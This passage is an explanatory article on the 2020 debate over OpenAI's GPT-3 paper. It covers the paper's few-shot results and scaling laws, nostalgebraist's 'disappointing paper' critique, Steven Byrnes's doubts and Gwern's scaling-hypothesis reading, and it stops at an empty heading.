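# The 2020 dispute over whether the GPT-3 paper was disappointing

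## What the GPT-3 paper did and what it reported

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The American company OpenAI introduced it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside such a program), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. The paper's main finding was that a large enough language model can often perform a task when its input contains a handful of solved examples, with no further training. On LessWrong, an online forum that AI safety researchers use, some readers found the paper disappointing, while others took it as strong evidence that models would keep improving as they grew larger.

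### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that determine the probabilities.

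Training sets the parameters. The model computes its probabilities for a passage of real text, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts every parameter to make the actual next token more likely. Researchers track progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss on it is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because nobody can predict with certainty how a text will continue.

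This first, general training on a large body of text is called pre-training. By 2020, researchers usually followed it with fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples of one task. They typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, such as film reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable. A task used this way to test a pre-trained model is called a downstream task. Each one needed its own dataset and its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

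Prompting leaves the parameters alone. A prompt is simply the text that a user gives the model to continue, and it can be written so that the natural continuation is the answer to a question. Here is a short one for translating English into French:

```
bread = pain
milk = lait
apple = pomme
cheese =
```

A good model should give "fromage" as the most likely continuation. The prompt holds three solved examples, so K, the number of examples, is 3. Brown and colleagues called a test few-shot when the prompt held several examples, one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held none, only a plain-language instruction describing the task. They called any improvement that comes from the prompt's content "in-context learning". They used the broader term "meta-learning", or learning to learn, for the whole process in which the model acquires a wide range of skills in pre-training and then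 adapts them to the task at hand within a single prompt.

### What came before

GPT-3's direct predecessor was GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) highlighted that GPT-2's writing could stay coherent for a page or more, though it took a few tries to get a good sample and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

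In the paper accompanying GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary web text contains many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and that a model with enough capacity would begin to learn those tasks because doing so helps it predict the text. They tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after it, and the summaries were worse without this hint.

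Most of GPT-2's scores were still poor. Its summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article. It correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while systems that could look up documents answered 30 to 50%. Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot performance "still far from use-able". Performance did improve steadily with size across the four models they trained, the smallest of which had 117 million parameters. For translation and question answering, they put solved example pairs in the prompt, so the few-shot method already existed in 2019, though nobody had studied it systematically.

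Eleven months later another OpenAI group put numbers on the gains from size. All ten of its members would also be authors of the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. Where neither data nor training time held a model back, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

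L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant fitted to the data. The formula is a power law, which means that multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Because the exponent is small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. A hundredfold increase, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, cuts it by about 30%. Halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. Similar laws held for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for the computing power used for training (0.050).

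Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how best to use more computing power. With ten times as much, their fits suggested training a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data, and stopping well before the model had learned all it could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the decision to build models as large as GPT-3 to this rule. The group saw no sign of the trends changing at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the loss must flatten out eventually, and they expected larger models to do better than existing ones. They measured loss on web pages, books and Wikipedia, but did not test how much a lower loss would improve a model's ability to answer questions or do arithmetic.

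### The experiment

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning, partly because it requires collecting a large labelled dataset for every new task. They also worried that a big model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn quirks of that dataset, so that its score overstates its ability. They pointed out that people usually need only a brief instruction or a couple of examples. A model can be prompted in the same way, without fine-tuning, but prompting GPT-2 had given results far below those of fine-tuned systems. They hypothesised that in-context learning would improve strongly with model size, as the loss had, and set out to test this.

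To test this, the researchers trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Strictly speaking, only the largest is GPT-3. It has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, a much bigger step than any other in the series, so a large rise in score between those two models may partly reflect the size of that step.

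GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2. The main difference was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Some of these layers in GPT-3 cover only nearby text, which saves computation. Each of the eight models was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of those came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

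Each model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, double GPT-2's limit. This capped the number of examples, K, which was usually between 10 and 100. For each test question the researchers drew K examples at random from the task's training set, put them in the prompt and added the question at the end. In multiple-choice tests they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Where a task had separate development data, they tried several values of K on it and used the best one for the final test. They tested the models this way on more than two dozen existing datasets, plus some tasks they invented. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, and left that to future work.

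### Three charts

The paper made much of its argument with three charts. One plots loss on held-out text against the computing power used in training, with a curve for each of the eight models and for six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Each curve falls during training and then levels off, and larger models level off at a lower loss. The best loss for a given amount of computing power follows the power law from the January paper, and continues to follow it, with only slight deviations, over a further hundredfold increase in computing power.

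Another chart shows in-context learning on a single invented task. The experimenters inserted random punctuation marks or spaces between the letters of a word, turning "succession" into "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to recover the original. The chart plots accuracy against K, the number of examples, for models of different sizes, with and without a sentence explaining the task. Accuracy rises with K, and more steeply for larger models. GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and about 67% with a hundred, while the 13-billion-parameter model reached 27% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues called this case "particularly striking" but said the general trends appeared in most of the tasks they studied.

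The last of the three plots average accuracy over 42 benchmarks against model size, with separate lines for zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests. All three lines climb, and the few-shot line climbs fastest, so the gap between prompts with examples and prompts without them widens as models grow. The paper concludes that "larger models are more proficient at in-context learning". It also warns against treating the average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in its own right. The average mixes very different tests, and on some of them guessing gets a third or a half of the answers right.

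### The scores

The table below gives the results that mattered most in the later argument. The scores are from spring 2020, and "best" means the best that Brown and colleagues could find at the time.

| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions | 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot, 71.2% few-shot | 60.5% for the best fine-tuned system without access to documents; 68.0% for a fine-tuned system with access |
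| SuperGLUE: average of eight language-understanding tests | 71.8 few-shot | 69.0 for fine-tuned BERT-Large; 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE): does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 49.4% few-shot | about 50% by guessing; 69.6% for fine-tuned BERT-Large; 76.1% for the best |
| ANLI, round 3: does one sentence follow from another? | 40.2% few-shot | about 33% by guessing; 48.3% for the best |
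| Two-digit addition; subtraction | 100%; 98.9% few-shot | about half right for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Three-digit addition; subtraction | 80.2%; 94.2% few-shot | under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% few-shot | under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% few-shot | under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
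| Using an invented word in a sentence | five sentences, all at least plausible in the authors' judgement | no other model reported |

Of the three factual-recall tests, GPT-3 did best on TriviaQA. With no examples it beat T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the questions, and with examples it also beat a system that could search 21 million documents. It did less well on the other two tests. On Natural Questions it scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with many, far above GPT-2's 4.1% but below the 36.6% that a fine-tuned T5 had reached. On WebQuestions the examples helped even more, raising its score from 14.4% to 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions or the style of the expected answers were unlike most of GPT-3's pre-training data.

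SuperGLUE was the standard benchmark for language understanding and the obvious place to compare prompting with fine-tuning. The reference system was BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with some 300 million parameters. It was fine-tuned on about 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 had 32 in the prompt for each task. GPT-3 scored higher than BERT-Large on four of the eight tests and lower on the other four. Its scores varied very widely. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0% against a best of 94.8%, but on WiC it did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings for WiC, and none worked well.

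The GPT-3 paper linked this failure to ANLI, a set of questions written to trip up language models. Both tests require comparing two sentences. All seven smaller models scored close to chance on ANLI, and GPT-3 itself rose clearly above chance only in the third and last round, where it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system. Some reading-comprehension results were also weak. On DROP, which requires counting or calculating from a passage, GPT-3 scored 36.5 when given examples, while the best system scored 89.1.

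Examples in the prompt did not always help. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, against a previous best of 68.0%. The paper suggested that one example may have been too few to reveal the fill-in-the-blank format. On the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3's scores in the three settings were within two points of one another.

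Brown and colleagues devised the arithmetic and word-scrambling tasks to avoid anything the model might have seen before. Each arithmetic test had 2,000 random problems in plain words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only exact answers counted. To check for memorisation, they searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. It answered 29.2% of the two-digit multiplication problems correctly. In word scrambling, its accuracy ranged from two-thirds on words with inserted symbols to almost zero on words spelled backwards, a task that none of the eight models could do.

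The paper also tested whether GPT-3 could use invented words in sentences. The researchers made up six words and defined them. They wrote an example sentence for the first, "whatpu", a small furry animal, and GPT-3 wrote sentences for the other five. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 produced a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The researchers considered "screeghed" a slightly awkward but plausible inflection of the verb. They made all the examples in one sitting and left none out. They presented the results as a qualitative demonstration, and five sentences are too few to show much more.

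GPT-3's training data came from the internet, as did much of the material in many existing benchmarks, so the model might have seen some test questions during training. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove the overlap beforehand, but a bug in their filter left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead they removed from each benchmark every question suspected of overlapping with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. This removed more than half the questions from a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed. They put a warning asterisk on the results for the Winograd schemas and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, neither of which appears in the table. They conceded that the remaining questions might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation.

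### What the authors left open

Brown and colleagues called language models "learners" in the paper's title, but they did not take a position on whether the models learn new tasks from a prompt. When examples in a prompt improve the answers, the model may be acquiring a skill from them, or the examples may only indicate which of its existing skills is wanted. In a footnote to the introduction, they wrote that their terms "are intended to remain agnostic" between learning a new task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training, and they used "meta-learning" to cover both.

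"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists among its limitations uncertainty about whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognises tasks from its training. It describes a spectrum from tasks that appear in the training data in the same form as the test to entirely new skills. In between, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of question answering. The paper suggests that GPT-3's place on this spectrum may vary by task. Translation must come from pre-training, since no one could learn French from a page of examples, while unscrambling words and using made-up ones seem the most likely to be newly learned. The results section makes the stronger claim that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time" when unscrambling words, because it could rarely do so without examples and such puzzles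 are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. It adds that this can't be confirmed with certainty.

The authors acknowledged other weaknesses. GPT-3's longer texts sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted earlier passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. It did little better than chance on some comparison tasks, which the authors thought might be because GPT-3 processes text in one direction, so each token's representation draws only on the text before it. Models like BERT use the text on both sides, and the authors conjectured that a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would perform better than GPT-3 when fine-tuned. GPT-3 was also expensive and inconvenient to run, and it was pre-trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

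The most general limitation Brown and colleagues described was that scaling up any model of this kind might eventually run into, "or could already be running into", the limits of its training objective. Next-token prediction gives every token equal weight, whether it is a crucial fact or a filler word, and a model trained on text alone has no experience of the physical world. They thought pure prediction would probably need to be combined with another approach, such as learning the objective from people, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (training by reward) or adding images to the training data.

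## Why nostalgebraist found the paper disappointing

In late May 2020, just after OpenAI released the paper, a Tumblr user asked the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist how GPT-3 compared with GPT-2. nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2" and that the paper was annoying. nostalgebraist (2020) combined this answer and a follow-up in a LessWrong post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The complaint was about the paper, and above all about the experiments that Brown and colleagues had chosen to run and emphasise.

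Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of language models. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes, one after another, and nostalgebraist started fine-tuning the smallest soon after it came out, then moved on to each larger one, using at least eleven bodies of text. Nostalgebraist also used GPT-2 to run a Tumblr bot, which had made more than 5,000 posts. For each post, a fine-tuned copy of the largest version wrote 10 to 20 candidates, a BERT model scored them by how well users were likely to respond, and a third model kept the tone within bounds.

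This work had convinced nostalgebraist that even GPT-2 had a real, if noisy, understanding of language. It had also shown that some kinds of failure and ignorance hardly improved from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. GPT-2 had come to feel like a familiar "character", and nothing in the paper showed that GPT-3 was a different one. In the comments, nostalgebraist compared the situation to that of a dog owner who has no doubt that dogs feel empathy but still thinks a clumsy study of the question is poor.

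### A bigger GPT-2

GPT-2, BERT and GPT-3 are all transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. The paper lists how transformers had grown since then, from BERT to GPT-2 and on to models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters from other groups. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance, because people did not yet know how much a transformer gained from being made much larger. By 2020 everyone knew this and several groups were building larger transformers, so nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as just the next in the series. The name also seemed misleading to nostalgebraist, since any of the three models in between could equally have been called GPT-3.

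Brown and colleagues would not have disputed the technical part of this criticism. They described their training method as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training, and said that their use of examples in the prompt was similar too. They and nostalgebraist disagreed about how much it mattered to scale up a known method this far.

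In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist still endorsed most of its criticisms but dropped the objection to the name, calling it an "inane gripe". In the same review, nostalgebraist retracted the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one on transformers that anyone could imagine in 2020. That was "just wrong, even as hyperbole", because GPT-3 was a bigger jump in scale than any earlier model and it was valuable to know what the result would be. The post had also treated it as settled that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones. By the time of the review, nostalgebraist still believed this but accepted that it had never been a consensus.

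### Scores as an end in themselves

Nostalgebraist thought the GPT-3 paper was written for researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text, who measure progress by scores on shared benchmarks. GPT-2 had been tested on those benchmarks too and had done badly on many of them, but its scores were interesting for what they revealed about the model. Nobody had trained GPT-2 specifically to write summaries, yet it produced something like a summary when a text ended in "TL;DR:". The post compares this to a child prodigy, whose performance impresses because of how little preparation lies behind it, and to a painter who shows off by painting with the wrong hand, even though no one would hang the picture.

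In nostalgebraist's reading, the GPT-3 paper treated benchmark scores as an end in themselves. The post invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The scores were also not outstanding. Researchers had created SuperGLUE because transformers had made its predecessor, GLUE, too easy, and GPT-3 finished well behind the best fine-tuned system on SuperGLUE. The post imagines a parent boasting that a ten-year-old mathematical prodigy has proved no theorems but can get a perfect score on a school mathematics test in under ten minutes. Nostalgebraist's answer to whether that is groundbreaking is "Sort of? Not especially?"

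This criticism was sharper in the later review. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 could do things no earlier model could, but thought the paper spent very little time looking for them. Most of the paper reproduced what BERT could already do. nostalgebraist found it underwhelming to match BERT with nearly six hundred times as many parameters, and called the result "if anything an inadvertent argument against prompting".

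Some of this criticism is unfair given the paper's purpose. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could do without fine-tuning, so it was natural to use the tests on which fine-tuned models had become known for doing well. They also ran an experiment much closer to what nostalgebraist cared about, in which several models each wrote short news articles to go with 25 real headlines. For each model, around 80 people in the United States judged which articles were machine-written. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest of the eight models and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. With articles of about 500 words, the figure for GPT-3 was again 52%. This experiment tested free writing, the use of GPT-2 that had impressed nostalgebraist most, but the post does not discuss it.

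### The curve against K

Nostalgebraist agreed that one claim would be important if the paper supported it, which was that a transformer could pick up a task on the fly from a few examples, as people do. This would answer some of the objections of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks. Evidence of the ability would appear in charts of performance against K, the number of examples in the prompt. The paper had dozens of charts of performance against model size, but on a first reading nostalgebraist found only one against K.

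That chart shows GPT-3's average score on SuperGLUE as K rises from 0 to 32, with horizontal lines marking the scores of fine-tuned systems. The average is 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. To nostalgebraist, this looked like a jump followed by "a pretty flat line", with little sign that the model learns more as it reads more. In the post, nostalgebraist also objects that the chart has no error bars and that, as its caption notes, GPT-3's scores come from the development questions while the horizontal lines come from the test questions, so the two aren't comparable.

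Brown and colleagues described the same curve as a steady improvement. They reported that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake the fine-tuned BERT-Large, and that going from one example to eight improved GPT-3 about as much as some 500,000 additional labelled examples improved BERT.

The numbers behind the chart support a reading somewhere between these. Much of the initial jump comes from WiC, the word-meaning test. With no examples, GPT-3's WiC score entered the average as zero. Guessing would get half of the questions right, so a zero points to a problem with the format of the answers or how they were scored. With one example, GPT-3 reached chance level on WiC, which alone accounts for about six of the 10.7 points the SuperGLUE average gained. On the other seven tests, the average rises gently and flattens out, from roughly 67 with no examples to 72 with one and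 76 with 32. The next 31 examples together added slightly less than the first one did, which is a real gain but weak evidence that the model keeps learning.

Results on the paper's other tests varied. On WebQuestions, OpenBookQA, the SAT analogies and Winogrande, the later examples together added more than the first. On QuAC they added less, and on ARC Challenge they undid nearly all of the first one's gain:

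| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average, development questions | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 (K = 32) |
| WebQuestions: factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 (K = 64) |
| OpenBookQA: elementary science | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 (K = 100) |
| SAT analogies: finding a pair of words related in the same way | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 (K = 20) |
| Winogrande: what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 (K = 50) |
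| QuAC: questions in a conversation about a text | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 (K = 5) |
| ARC Challenge: harder school science | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 (K = 50) |

Results like these were available to nostalgebraist. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who took the opposite view of the paper, complained in the comments that half its charts compared zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores, which are different values of K. He was right, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because three points don't show where a curve bends, and the gain per additional example in the table is small everywhere. Still, anyone who relied on the SuperGLUE chart alone would underestimate how much examples could help on some tests.

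The second half of the post discusses a chart that nostalgebraist had at first overlooked. It shows accuracy at removing random symbols from words, which rises with K, the number of examples in the prompt, and rises fastest for the largest model. nostalgebraist found this "more impressive" and understood the chart's purpose. If examples help large models more than small ones, then combining size and prompting improves results by more than the sum of their separate effects, which justifies the paper's whole strategy. But that strategy was for scoring well on benchmarks, and nostalgebraist had trouble seeing what the chart implied about a model's understanding of language.

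### The neglected experiment

Nostalgebraist found one part of the paper more remarkable than most, a test with invented words that takes up about a page. GPT-3 read that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, then wrote a sentence about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles", turning the verb into a plural noun. Linguists use very similar tests to study children. In the best known, the wug test, a child sees a picture of a made-up creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and has to supply the word "wugs". Earlier language models had trouble with this sort of task, and Marcus had emphasized this in his critique of GPT-2.

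The paper treated this success as a minor result, but nostalgebraist thought it deserved the most prominent place. The post counts six successes in six attempts, but the correct count is five out of five because one of the six was the human-written example. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the test on a larger sample, calculate a score or check how the smaller models did, although they did all of this for about 40 other tasks, most of which nostalgebraist considered far less interesting.

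This is the post's strongest criticism. Invented words are harder to test, since a program can mark 2,000 sums or 10,000 unscrambled words, but only a person can say whether a sentence uses "farduddle" sensibly. But the same researchers had recruited hundreds of people to judge news articles, so they could easily have had a panel judge the use of a few hundred invented words. That would have measured something the standard benchmarks missed. In the post, nostalgebraist also criticises the arithmetic tests, arguing that nobody who can add needs 50 examples of addition.

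### Three answers of "no"

Under the post, a commenter called dxu argued at length that the paper was significant for what it implied about prompting as models continued to grow, and that nostalgebraist had missed this. nostalgebraist replied that it is hard to prove a paper has no value, because a critic may always have overlooked some merit, so the best a critic can do is list every merit they can think of and test each. nostalgebraist then considered three things that few-shot prompting might turn out to be at very large scale, and answered "no" to all of them.

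One way to view prompting was as a practical tool. In nostalgebraist's experience of applied machine learning, spending a few days labelling examples of the exact problem had usually worked better than anything possible without them. Prompting saved those days, but users then had to spend time searching for a prompt that worked and a way to extract the answer, and they got worse results from a model that was vastly more expensive to run. nostalgebraist therefore thought people would always prefer fine-tuning.

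Another was a demonstration that transformers can reason about anything. A model that could do so ought to get better at every task as it gets better at predicting text. GPT-3's loss had fallen smoothly, but its results were uneven across tasks. Some weaknesses, such as everyday physics, persisted at every size, and arithmetic, a basic skill, appeared only in the largest models and was unreliable even there.

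The last was a component of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In the paper's graphs for individual tasks, nostalgebraist saw no clear trend towards human performance on most tasks, though dxu disputed this. Without such a trend, a transformer could be part of an AGI only if engineers found a better way than prompting to draw on its knowledge, such as having another part of the system fine-tune it. Otherwise the AGI would need a different kind of model.

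These answers are less critical of transformers than they seem, because all three concern prompting. nostalgebraist believed that fine-tuning was already a very good way to get at what a transformer knew. On this view, few-shot prompting gave researchers a second, worse way to reach the same knowledge. If prompting turned out to work much better than the paper's scores suggested, most of nostalgebraist's case would fail.

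The answer about practical tools also rested on a misreading of OpenAI's plans. In the later review, nostalgebraist explained that it had seemed obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting for real work, so the paper's results must be meant to illustrate the model's properties. But OpenAI expected people to work with language models entirely through prompts in ordinary language, and nostalgebraist was "blindsided" when it began offering access to GPT-3 on that basis some time after the post.

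### A different kind of doubt

Other sceptics on the forum had quite different reasons. That summer, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, guessed in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) that the answer might be no. He had so little confidence in his guess that he almost deleted the post, and in 2023 he added a warning not to assume that he still agreed with it.

Byrnes started from a theory that the brain understands things by searching through an enormous stock of generative models, which are internal models of what could have produced the thing perceived. Someone who hears "banana blanket" tries out possibilities for a second or two and settles on a blanket with pictures of bananas. Byrnes suggested that GPT-3 had learned to imitate this search. He believed that it had acquired human-like concepts and could combine them much as people do, but he expected it to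 fall short in several ways because its machinery was built for something else.

Byrnes's main worry was about new concepts. He was confident that a future GPT could learn to use a physics term such as "quantum capacitance" after reading many texts that used it. He doubted that it could do so after training on a single good explanation, as a person can, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. He also thought that the design limited how much computation the model could do before answering. GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers and must then produce a token, whereas a person who is stuck can keep searching. With less confidence, he suggested that the model's imitation might break down in strange ways on inputs unlike its training data.

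Byrnes and nostalgebraist both doubted that a larger GPT alone would amount to general intelligence and thought that other components might be needed, but they disagreed sharply about the evidence in the GPT-3 paper. Byrnes wrote that there was "little doubt" that the model could adapt quickly and flexibly to the text in its prompt. Nostalgebraist had looked for a similar ability in the SuperGLUE chart and not found it. Byrnes's objection was that the model keeps no knowledge from this adaptation once the prompt is gone. Steeper curves would have answered much of nostalgebraist's case but not Byrnes's.

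A commenter soon raised a good objection to the argument about thinking time. He or she reported that GPT-3 could sometimes answer a question it had got wrong if the prompt encouraged it to work through the problem in writing, because each sentence it wrote became input for the next. Byrnes conceded that this helped "to some extent". Developers have since made this kind of written reasoning a standard part of their models, so the number of layers no longer sets the limit he described.

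### Whether disappointment was the consensus

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks, and wrote that "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" had been "the consensus". He linked to two examples, nostalgebraist's post and a thread of the same title on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning, which are weak evidence of a consensus.

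The response on LessWrong suggests that nostalgebraist's view was not the general opinion. The most upvoted comment under the post, by Daniel Kokotajlo, disagreed with it. Another commenter observed that the post had attracted many downvotes, unlike nostalgebraist's earlier ones, and argued that it did not deserve them. One reader called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI". Nostalgebraist did not claim to speak for a majority, and explained that the post's critical tone was meant to head off the hype that the name GPT-3 was bound to produce, which would have been unnecessary if most people already shared the post's view.

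Peer reviewers were more favourable still. In 2020 Brown and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, which published the four reviews. One reviewer called the work "ground-breaking", recommended it for the best paper award and, after Brown and colleagues had replied to the reviews, noted a "clear consensus" on its quality and impact. Two other reviewers were also positive. The conference later named the paper an Outstanding Paper.

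The fourth reviewer made criticisms very similar to nostalgebraist's, writing that the gains were unsurprising, that the only difference from GPT-2 was scale, and that the paper offered few scientific insights. The reviewer also raised the same doubt about examples in the prompt, asking whether the flattening curve for symbol removal meant that GPT-3 was approaching its limit at around K = 100. Despite these criticisms, the reviewer judged the paper worth accepting for its engineering and the breadth of its tests.

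This evidence doesn't show how machine-learning researchers in general reacted in the first few days, which may be what Gwern had in mind. The reviewers wrote later, when GPT-3 was already famous enough that the fourth reviewer complained about the media attention. But on LessWrong, where the reaction to nostalgebraist's post is on record, disappointment was a minority view that many readers disliked.

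## Why Gwern read the paper as strong evidence for scaling

In the comments under nostalgebraist's post criticizing the paper, Gwern called nostalgebraist "basically Reviewer #3", academic slang for a peer reviewer who is never satisfied, and then alleged bad faith when nostalgebraist asked what the paper's main significance was. Another commenter objected that this was uncalled for, and nostalgebraist later wrote that the very critical comments had raised serious doubts about continuing to write such posts for LessWrong.

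Gwern gave his reasons at length elsewhere, first in his monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020). He later moved them to a separate essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The central argument dates from 2020, but he has kept adding to the essay. The introduction mentions the public access to GPT-3 that OpenAI began to offer in summer 2020, dated notes run from October 2020 to October 2025, and an appendix on whether language models become agents draws on later systems.

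Gwern defended the scaling hypothesis, the view that training simple networks at ever larger scale is enough to produce general intelligence. He did not think GPT-3 had reached general intelligence, and called it "an idiot savant of text". But he described such a model as "Not the whole picture, but a big part" when he asked himself whether it was part of a general intelligence.

### A curve that did not bend

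Before GPT-3, several large models from other groups had made Gwern suspect that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many, and its loss still closely followed the power law. Gwern took this to mean that models with trillions of parameters were possible and useful.

A falling loss shows only that a model predicts text better, so Gwern cited in-context learning as evidence that scale also brought new abilities. OpenAI had added no mechanism to make GPT-3 learn from examples, yet it did better when its prompt contained some. He thought GPT-2 had learned to do common language tasks and that GPT-3 had gone further by learning how to pick up new ones. He suggested that the attention layers act as a temporary memory, adapting the model during a single prompt as parameter changes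 do in ordinary training.

Gwern's reading goes further than that of Brown and colleagues, who stayed neutral on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt. The ability did not surprise them, since they had set out to test whether it grew with scale. But Gwern was right that nobody had designed a mechanism for it. This supports his case because many researchers assumed that learning to learn would require special architectures or algorithms.

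### Old, cheap and badly prompted

Gwern also saw GPT-3's weaknesses as a reason for optimism, reasoning that if a model with so many obvious flaws could do this much, a better one of the same size should do more. OpenAI had kept a design from early 2018, largely because the software already worked. The model processed text in only one direction, could process only a short stretch at a time, and had been trained on web pages and other plain text, with no images or video. The usual ways of picking tokens from its probabilities were crude. Gwern blamed some of its poor benchmark scores on bad prompts and on the way text was divided into tokens. Tokens cut long numbers into irregular chunks, and he reported that writing the numbers with commas markedly improved GPT-3's five-digit addition.

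Despite their dispute, Gwern and nostalgebraist both thought that the standard benchmarks missed what was interesting about these models. Gwern wrote that nothing in GPT-3's scores on the usual tests would lead anyone to expect its jokes and poems, and he urged people to read samples instead of graphs. Nostalgebraist considered this a failure of the paper, while Gwern concluded that the model was better than the paper made it look. The risk in Gwern's reading is that anyone who blames the prompt for every bad score and credits the model for every good one can no longer use the scores to test the hypothesis. The comma example avoids this problem because it shows a specific score rising when a specific obstacle is removed, but Gwern offered few such checks.

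He also argued that GPT-3 was cheap. By the estimate he used, the training run cost about $5 million at list prices, though he noted that the whole research project must have cost much more. That was a huge sum for machine learning, enough to pay several researchers for a year, but the Manhattan Project cost about 4,500 times as much after allowing for inflation, and ITER, the international fusion reactor, has cost more than 5,000 times as much. Training GPT-3 took only about twice the computing power estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind had built three years earlier. Gwern thought that $10 million to $100 million would pay for models with trillions of parameters, even without the efficiency gains he expected. "Eyeballing the graphs", he guessed that models would solve the Winogrande pronoun test by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

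The cost of training a model is also spread over many uses, because its owner can run many copies, compress it into smaller models or build it into other systems. Users could get the equivalent of hundreds of specialised models from GPT-3 by changing the prompt, and Gwern compared this with the researchers, datasets and training runs that each specialised model would have needed. His comparison is fair only where prompting works well enough to replace the specialised model, which nostalgebraist doubted.

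### Who would build the next one

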